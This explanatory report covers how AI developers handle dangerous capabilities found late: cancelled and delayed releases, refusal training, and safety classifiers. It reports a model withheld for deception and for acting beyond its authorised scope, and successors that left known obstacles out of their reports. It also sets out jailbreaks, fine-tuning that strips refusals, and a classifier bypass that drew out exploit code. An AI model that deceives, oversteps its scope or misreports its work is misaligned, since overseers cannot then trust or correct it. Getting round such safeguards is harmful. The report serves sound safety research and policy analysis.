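On September 28, less than four weeks after that release, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, added that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope the user had authorised and one on reporting the actions it had taken.

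These were problems of conduct, and OpenAI did not cite a newly found dangerous capability. Within one month, it had released a model at the most severe level of its cyber scale and cancelled a later one because it behaved worse. Anthropic had earlier withheld Mythos Preview, a well-behaved model, because of what it could do. Good results on either capability or conduct do not make up for bad results on the other in a release decision.

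A developer that cancels a release can still keep the model. Davis (2026), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that OpenAI would investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and use the same base model for further research. A base model has finished pretraining and already has most of its knowledge. If the concern had been a dangerous capability from pretraining, every later version built on that base model would probably have started with it.

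On November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement, which concerns how much a model can contribute to building better AI. On most tests of conduct, the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI therefore released models with a fault related to the one in the version it had cancelled.

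The day after the cancellation, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford, had warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily deal with its cause. Barez wanted developers to investigate what produces such behaviour and to show that any improvement holds beyond those tests. The warning applies to any delay, since a developer that spends the time improving test scores may end up releasing much the same model.

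### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that described several recent delays at Anthropic. In a passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model", moving the start from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also described a delay to training. Some news reports confused these delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presented the six weeks as a delay to the latest model's public release.

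Amodei said Anthropic had delayed training the new model mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, and the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Delaying training is a precaution taken before a model exists, so it does not remedy a late finding. But better security makes the weights harder to steal, and theft remains a risk even when a developer withholds a finished model.

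In another passage quoted by Johnson, Amodei described the delays to existing models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, because its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting the model's use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Both delays gave Anthropic time to improve safeguards that had not kept pace with its models' capabilities.

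Anthropic also said it would try another limit on internal use. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Without a wait, a model could speed up the development of its successors before anyone properly understands it, even if the company never releases it. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei proposed waiting much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for models significantly more powerful than earlier ones.

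Outsiders can't easily judge how much a developer gives up by delaying a release. On the LessWrong post, a commenter called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, replied to the general suspicion by pointing to other sacrifices, including moving researchers to safety work. Nolan reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Moving staff is better evidence of sacrifice than the delay alone, because those people stop building more capable models. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not seem alarmed.

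### What company rules and laws require

The companies' own rules leave them a lot of discretion after a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for sufficient safeguards at the High and Critical levels, but the company decides what is sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A Critical finding therefore requires no minimum delay, and OpenAI could release Astra two days after confirming one.

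Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. The policy's third version, in force by then, requires regular public reports on the risks from its models. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would have stayed low even with a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. The best-known case of a developer withholding a model for its capabilities was therefore voluntary, and another company, or Anthropic at another time, could decide differently.

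Few laws specify when a developer must hold a model back. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it sets no capability level at which they must withhold a model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department instead used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

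Amodei wants legislation that would require developers to hold back dangerous models. As Ortutay reported, one proposal would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Another would limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei is open to both but prefers the threshold rule, because a company could then move faster by building safer technology. A limit on computing power would slow careful and careless developers equally. However, the threshold rule depends more on good tests, because a regulator can measure computing power more easily than a model's capabilities.

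### Who decides, and how long a delay lasts

Academics who welcomed the GPT-6.1 cancellation still objected that OpenAI had judged its own model. Barez told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and called for independent oversight and a way to learn how companies make them. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments, not AI companies, to lead on regulation and set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

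This objection has force because the company that decides whether to delay a release is also the one the delay hurts. Amodei estimated that holding back the Mythos-class models had probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead of several months. Leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, by his account, so even a six-week delay can affect who is ahead. That pressure gives a company a reason to find its safeguards good enough. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, work inside the company with employee-like access. They can check what Anthropic reports about its models, but the arrangement is voluntary and the company still makes the final decision.

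Competitors also limit what a delay can achieve. In October 2026 Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos-class models and about four months after it released one to the public. Even if Anthropic had never released them, another developer would have had nearly the same capability by October. Amodei cites such rivals in rejecting a complete halt, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but supports slowing down enough to develop the technology safely.

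The main reply is that even a few months are valuable if defenders use them. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. It argues that defenders should get advanced models now, so they can find and fix weaknesses before the ability to attack becomes widely available. Project Glasswing and Daybreak Blue both apply this idea. A partner in such a project that fixes a flaw in a widely used program protects the program's users from every model that could have found the flaw, including those of rival developers.

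How well this works depends on whether someone repairs the flaws a model finds and whether the people who run the software install the repairs. OpenAI acknowledges that insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance have troubled cybersecurity for decades, and a better tool for finding flaws does not remove those obstacles. If partners find flaws faster than anyone can repair them, many will still be unrepaired when the next capable model arrives.

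The argument is weaker for biological weapons. Defenders cannot fix people's vulnerability to a new pathogen the way they can fix a flaw in software, and vaccines and other protections usually take longer to develop and distribute than the few months a company can expect to stay ahead. For a late finding in biology, a delay helps mainly if the developer uses the time to make the model, or the system around it, harder to misuse.

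## Refusal training

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is the quickest way to make a finished model harder to misuse. Post-training usually includes some already. When testing finds a dangerous capability late, the developer adds more refusal training for that capability.

### How a model learns to decline

The developer first needs examples of harmful requests and responses to them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used other language models to produce theirs for *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. One model wrote harmful requests, and they chose a varied sample of these. For each request, they collected a harmful answer from a model trained to be helpful and a refusal from a model instructed to refuse.

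In the simplest form of training, the model only imitates the refusals. Sheshadri and colleagues also used the harmful answers, adjusting the weights to make the refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable. Preference training also works from pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as rewards for the model in training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the weights directly from the pairs, without a second model. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists RLHF and DPO among the widely used defences.

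A model that practises only refusing will start to decline requests that it should answer, a fault called over-refusal. To prevent this, developers add harmless requests paired with helpful answers to the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues alternated refusal training with ordinary conversations for one model. For another, they added a penalty whenever the model's predictions on such conversations drifted from the original model's, and this generally worked better. Zou and colleagues also included requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a computer process. Refusing dangerous requests while answering harmless ones is harder in biology, where a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may need the same answer about a virus.

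Refusal training is fast because it starts from the finished model and needs relatively few examples. Every training run by Sheshadri and colleagues took less than 12 hours, and most used a single processor. Their models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters (weights), so a leading model would need much more computing power. Its developer would also have to decide which requests to refuse, get experts to check the examples and repeat the safety tests. Even with these steps, refusal training is far quicker than a new pretraining run.

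### Why the knowledge stays

Refusal training scores only a model's answers. The model can score well by responding differently to certain requests, and the training does not penalise it for still storing the facts. The harmless examples even reward the model for keeping its general knowledge of biology or programming. A model also needs some grasp of a subject to recognise which requests about it are dangerous. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier researchers who likened fine-tuning to changing a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities.

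Two papers from June 2024 suggested that refusal training changes a model only superficially. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* used the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. An answer that opens with an apology and a refusal tends to continue as a refusal, even in a model with no safety training. Making such openings more likely was enough to make a model without safety training about as safe as one with it. The protection quickly failed when an answer began in some other way.

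*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced refusals to one simple feature of a model's internal activity. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered many more of them when the researchers suppressed this feature. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests.

Later work found a more complicated mechanism. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two papers from 2025. One found that many different internal features can control refusal. The other found that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes, so a model may still register a request as harmful while it answers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer goes on, and used it to make models refuse partway through. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*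 (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different feature for each, but strengthening any of them had much the same effect, apparently because they have a common core. The 2024 result was too simple, but it was right that refusal depends on a small part of what happens inside a model.

In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described safety training in current models as shallow, with its effect concentrated in the first few tokens of a response. It proposes having the model assess each request before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the effect of the training across the whole assessment.

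An experiment on OLMoE, a small open mixture-of-experts model, gives more direct evidence that safety training can leave the dangerous parts of a network unchanged. This type of model sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. According to *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), ordinary safety fine-tuning raised the share of harmless responses from 10–47%, depending on which of three kinds of attack was used, to at least 99%. When the researchers made the trained model send each request through the experts the original would have used, the share fell to 54–61%. Much of the improvement had come from steering harmful requests away from the unsafe experts. A training method designed to repair those experts kept the share at 94% or more in the same test.

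### How much refusals conceal

If refusals hide knowledge without removing it, they should hide more in larger models, which know more. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this by comparing released open-weight models with versions whose refusals they had removed. They used Meta's Llama 3 in sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

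They measured knowledge with WMDP, the multiple-choice test on hazardous subjects that Deeb and Roger also used. They took whichever option the model rated most probable, so a model could not lower its score by refusing. They measured compliance with 1,111 openly harmful questions on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and had another language model judge whether each response complied. They then combined the two results:

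effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference in this product between the stripped model and the released one. The table gives the biology results for Llama 3, with products calculated from the published accuracy and compliance rates. The same type of fine-tuning produced every stripped model in the table.

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy, released / stripped | Compliance, released / stripped | Effective capability, released / stripped | Safety gap |
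|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% / 57% | 2% / 58% | 0.01 / 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3B | 66% / 67% | 3% / 70% | 0.02 / 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8B | 73% / 73% | 0% / 73% | 0.00 / 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 82% / 82% | 18% / 78% | 0.15 / 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405B | 85% / 85% | 3% / 80% | 0.03 / 0.68 | 0.65 |

Removing refusals barely changed accuracy at any model size. The effective capability of the modified models rose steadily with size, while that of most released models stayed close to zero. Someone who tested only the released versions would have found the 405B model about as safe as the 1B model. The gap between modified and released models did not widen with every increase in size, because the released 70B model complied with far more requests than the next smaller and larger ones.

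In the Qwen family, the gap widened partly because refusals improved. The smallest released model complied with 74% of the biology requests, so it had hardly any safeguard to remove. The largest complied with 21% as released and 92% once its safeguard was removed, which gives a gap of about 0.60.

Fine-tuning the Llama models to remove refusals usually lowered their scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although larger models lost less. A second technique for removing refusals left the quality of answers almost unchanged. Refusals also weakened when the researchers fine-tuned models on safe answers alone, so a company that adapts an open model may damage its safeguards by accident.

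The product is a rough measure. It assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as it answers WMDP's milder ones, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge may overstate the danger. It also gives small models credit for guessing. Two model families are too few to establish a general rule, and neither had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. But the central finding, that removing refusals hardly changes accuracy, held for nearly every model in the study and agrees with the earlier results on Llama 3.1.

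### What published refusal rates measure

Developers report how often their models handle harmful requests safely. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. In tests through the API (the interface that software developers use) without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation), 96.34% of the responses to harmful requests were harmless, so about one harmful request in 27 received some help. The model refused 0.09% of benign requests on sensitive subjects.

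The share of harmless responses was higher in Anthropic's own app than through the API, at 98.54%, but so was the share of benign requests refused, at 0.47%. The app's system prompt contains safety instructions, but these may not explain the whole difference, because the model always reasons before answering in the app, while the API figures combine results with and without reasoning.

These rates do not rise with every release. Opus 5 scored slightly below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on harmful requests through the API. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the next model, Opus 5.5, scored slightly lower again. A single overall rate can also hide differences between types of use. Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, it refused malicious requests less often than any other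 model in the comparison.

The 96.34% figure is an average over many subjects, so it does not give the rate for weapons or exploits. Opus 5 did worse mainly on illegal substances and disordered eating, where it sometimes gave too much practical detail. The test used single requests, and Anthropic reports results for long conversations and deliberate attacks separately. OpenAI's figure of 91.5% for Astra came from attempts to bypass refusals, so the two companies' numbers are not comparable. Anthropic ran its test without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public product, so its figure does not reflect all the safeguards a malicious user would face.

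A refusal rate also doesn't measure what a model could do if it stopped refusing, as the earlier comparison of o1 and Gemini showed.

### Attempts to make refusals sturdier

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to bypass by training on a model's internal activity as well as its answers. In each step of latent adversarial training, an algorithm looks for a small disturbance to the internal activity that makes the model more likely to give a harmful answer. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the disturbance. Researchers hope that a model trained this way will also withstand attacks nobody has thought of yet.

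Sheshadri and colleagues tried the method on Llama 3 8B, using plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack. On average across the six, these succeeded about 20% of the time against the released model, 6% after further refusal training, and 2% after a version of that training that included latent adversarial training. That version used nine times as much computation as the refusal training alone, and the model's score on a general-knowledge exam fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers still found prompts by hand that got past the model's refusals.

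Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in the same year, disrupt the internal activity that leads to a harmful answer. Training uses harmful text and text on which the model should behave as before, and minimises

a × max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) + b × ‖h_new − h_old‖

Here h_old is the original model's internal activity on a piece of text, and h_new is the activity of the model in training. The cosine is 1 when the two patterns of activity point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, so the first term pushes the model's activity on the harmful text away from the original. The second term keeps its activity on the other text close to the original. Training gradually shifts weight from a to b. After training, if the model starts to write something harmful, its answer should break down, whatever the prompt.

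Circuit breakers cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the model's scores on two general tests fell by less than 1%. On another small model, Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. An older kind of adversarial training lowered Mistral's rate only to 31.7% and harmed its conversational ability more. Zou and colleagues described circuit breakers as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output, but their main tests did not include fine-tuning.

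In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training, to suppress hazardous-biology knowledge in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Both versions withstood many prompt-based attacks and resisted answering even when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. But fine-tuning on hazardous text brought the knowledge back. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did too, which shows that the circuit breakers had only suppressed the knowledge.

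Newer defences have had similar trouble. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six treatments meant to withstand malicious fine-tuning and found that they eroded as the training went on. An attacker can decide how long to train after the developer has chosen a defence and released the model. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), one defence for a Llama model held after fine-tuning on five harmful examples but had failed by one hundred. Refusal rates dropped to zero for two defences when attackers knew how the defences worked. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reviews methods that spread refusal over more of an answer or make it harder to locate in the network, and cites evidence that fine-tuning adapted to a defence can defeat tamper-resistant safeguards as a class.

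Some defences appeared to work because the model refused harmless requests as well as harmful ones. After one repair in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, the model refused 98% of harmful requests but also 66% of benign ones. *INSEP* (2026) reports that a model with latent adversarial training seemed to do little harm after tampering only because it refused everything. The paper also notes that researchers typically test each defence against at most one attack of the kind the paper studies. A developer choosing among these methods therefore needs to know how often the model refuses benign requests and how the defence performs against several attacks designed with it in mind.

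### Hosted and open-weight models

Refusal training is worth doing as soon as testing finds a dangerous capability late in a hosted model's development. Users can reach the model only through requests, so the knowledge in its weights matters less as long as it refuses harmful ones, and the developer can retrain it when someone finds a way around the refusals. However, a model that complies with a few per cent of harmful requests will do so often when millions of people use it, and a determined user can keep rephrasing a refused request. Anthropic does not rely on refusals alone for its most capable models. It can offer Fable to everyone because of the model's additional safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Developers that let customers fine-tune a hosted model also have to retest its refusals after fine-tuning, since even harmless training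 can weaken them.

For an open-weight model, refusal training mainly deters casual misuse. It does little to stop anyone willing to fine-tune the refusals away or download a copy from which someone else has removed them, and efforts to make refusals sturdier have so far only made them harder to remove. The developer should therefore base its decision on what the model can do without refusals, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

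## Classifiers that block or reroute requests

A blocking classifier is a separate system that checks the requests people send to a model, and often the model's answers, and blocks the dangerous ones or sends them to a weaker model. Because it doesn't change the main model's weights, a developer can add one late in development and change it after release.

### How developers build a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Anthropic uses. The developer first writes a policy, called a constitution, that lists what the system should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed subjects include school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the blocked ones include obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. Without the list of allowed subjects, the classifier flags too many harmless questions.

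A helpful-only model then writes requests on every subject in the policy, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developer makes more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Another model generates new attacks, and contractors supply ordinary harmless requests. The developer fine-tunes a language model on all of these examples to score how likely any text is to be harmful.

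Anthropic's first system had two such classifiers. One read each request before the model answered. The other read the answer as the model wrote it and updated its score after every token, so the system could cut off an answer partway. In training, Sharma and colleagues calculated this score as

score at token t = (1 − w) × (estimate at token t) + w × (highest estimate so far)

and raised w gradually from 0 to 1. The highest estimate matters most in use, since crossing the threshold once is enough to end the answer. Training on the highest estimate from the beginning can be unstable, which is why they phased it in.

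The developer still has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system intervenes. Sharma and colleagues tried many settings and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without blocking too many harmless requests. One of their limits allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of longer conversations. Finally, the developer has people attack the finished system.

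### Choosing the threshold

Almost everyone who uses a popular model has harmless reasons, so even a very accurate classifier stops more harmless requests than harmful ones. The invented figures below are for a model that receives 100 harmful requests and 1,000,000 harmless ones.

| Threshold (invented figures) | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of everything blocked |
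|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 500 | 13.8% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 15 more attacks and blocks 4,500 more harmless requests, or 300 for each extra attack. Lowering it again to low catches only four more attacks and blocks 11,250 more harmless requests for each one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm one missed attack could do. A developer worried about biological weapons may accept it, while one worried about minor fraud probably would not.

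A developer can limit how much a low threshold disrupts harmless use in two ways. It can send flagged requests to a weaker model, so that a user with a harmless question still gets an answer. It can also have a second, more accurate classifier check whatever the first one flags. Suppose the second classifier in this example flags 96 of the 99 harmful requests and clears 99% of the harmless ones. The system then catches 96 attacks and blocks only 500 harmless requests, and the expensive second classifier runs on only 5% of the traffic. Anthropic has used both methods.

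### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise needs reliable help with most of them. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, and this reasoning applies best to amateurs because an expert may need help with only one or two steps.

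To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a helpful-only model's answer. None of the 113 reports they submitted succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six.

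The prototype was too strict to sell because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's app. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, using a smaller model, a longer list of allowed subjects and new thresholds. In automated tests on jailbreak attempts held out of training, the model with classifiers blocked over 95%, compared with 14% for the same model relying on refusal training alone. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says this rise was not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

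The long human test and the low refusal rate therefore came from different systems. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four participants had got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic noted that the challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough and the company did not update the classifiers during it.

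Sharma and colleagues also measured how much classifiers add to refusal training. They ran a random sample of prompts from the prototype's human testers against several set-ups. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a helpful-only model and 14% on one with refusal training. Adding the classifier that reads requests cut the rate to 2%, and adding the one that reads answers cut it to 0.5%. The rates were low even without safeguards, probably because testers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the classifiers.

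### The 2026 successor

Further attacks on the first system exploited the fact that it judged requests and answers separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its request. This worked better but took 50% more compute. They made up for the extra compute by having a small classifier screen everything and a larger one check only what the small one flagged.

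In the final version, a probe does the first screening, which is cheap because it reuses internal activity that the main model has to produce anyway. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. They averaged the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word would not stop an answer. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system acts on a combination of the two:

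final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination did better than either part alone because the two tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic ran the system in the background during a month of ordinary use of Claude Sonnet 4.5, without blocking anyone. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues had people try to get each version to answer eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

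| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system, rebuilt for comparison | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

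The clearest improvement is the saving in computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. The post also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, but that figure compares 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025, which came from a small sample. Compared with the rebuilt first system, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate versions refused fewer harmless requests than the final one.

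The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about four at the first system's rate and about two at the rate of the version with two separate classifiers, so the low count could partly be luck. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the previous version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

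Even a successful jailbreak can leave an attacker with worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of the attacks on a test of graduate-level science, where Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two results worried them more, since it suggests that someone could find an attack that degrades the answers less.

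### One model released as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, is the most prominent case of a developer relying on classifiers to sell a model with a dangerous capability. Two months earlier, the company had restricted Mythos Preview to vetted partners. It released the successor as two products with the same weights: Mythos 5 for a small number of those partners, and Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, for everyone. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled its cyber safeguards staff by moving people from other teams. It later released version 5.1 in the same two forms.

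Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk, and work on building leading AI models. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Software developers using the API got a refusal with an explanation unless they had arranged for another model to take over. At launch, Anthropic said rerouting happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

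Rerouting limits users to what the weaker model can do, so it protects best when that model is much less capable. The gap was large on cyber tasks. Anthropic reported in the system card that Mythos 5 turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The cyber classifiers used the two-stage design from January. On a benchmark of exploits for the engine that runs web code in Chrome, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns, though no one in that test was trying to evade them.

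Several teams did try to evade the safeguards before the launch:

- In a public bounty programme, people made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on one of the simpler tasks, and no universal one. A smaller private programme on Fable itself produced no successes in 2,000 submissions.
- Anthropic's automated attacker, which could start again whenever the classifiers blocked it, completed 5% of a set of short tasks with Fable. It completed 57% with Opus 4.8 under that model's ordinary safeguards.
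- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, got answers to single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. About two days later it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one.

The bounty participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, so the first result probably makes the safeguards look stronger than they were. AISI described its findings as interim and warned against using the time it took as a measure of the safeguards' strength. Anthropic wanted the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

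### The export-control order of June 12

Three days after the launch, the US government heard about a bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the department sent the letter containing the order.

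Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the step unprecedented. The department had previously held that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The order relied partly on rules about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal powers.

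Anthropic meanwhile worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. On June 26 the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic gave no figure for variations on it. It acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

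The repair took less than three weeks and left the main model unchanged, but users everywhere lost access to the model in the meantime. A developer that relies on classifiers has to be ready to make such repairs again. Anthropic set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and opened a programme for outside researchers to submit them. It had already begun keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

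### How serious the bypass was

Accounts of the bypass differ. Mayer Brown, drawing on public reporting, says senior officials were warned that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. If the warning was right, anyone who learned the method could have used Fable to get Mythos's cyber capabilities.

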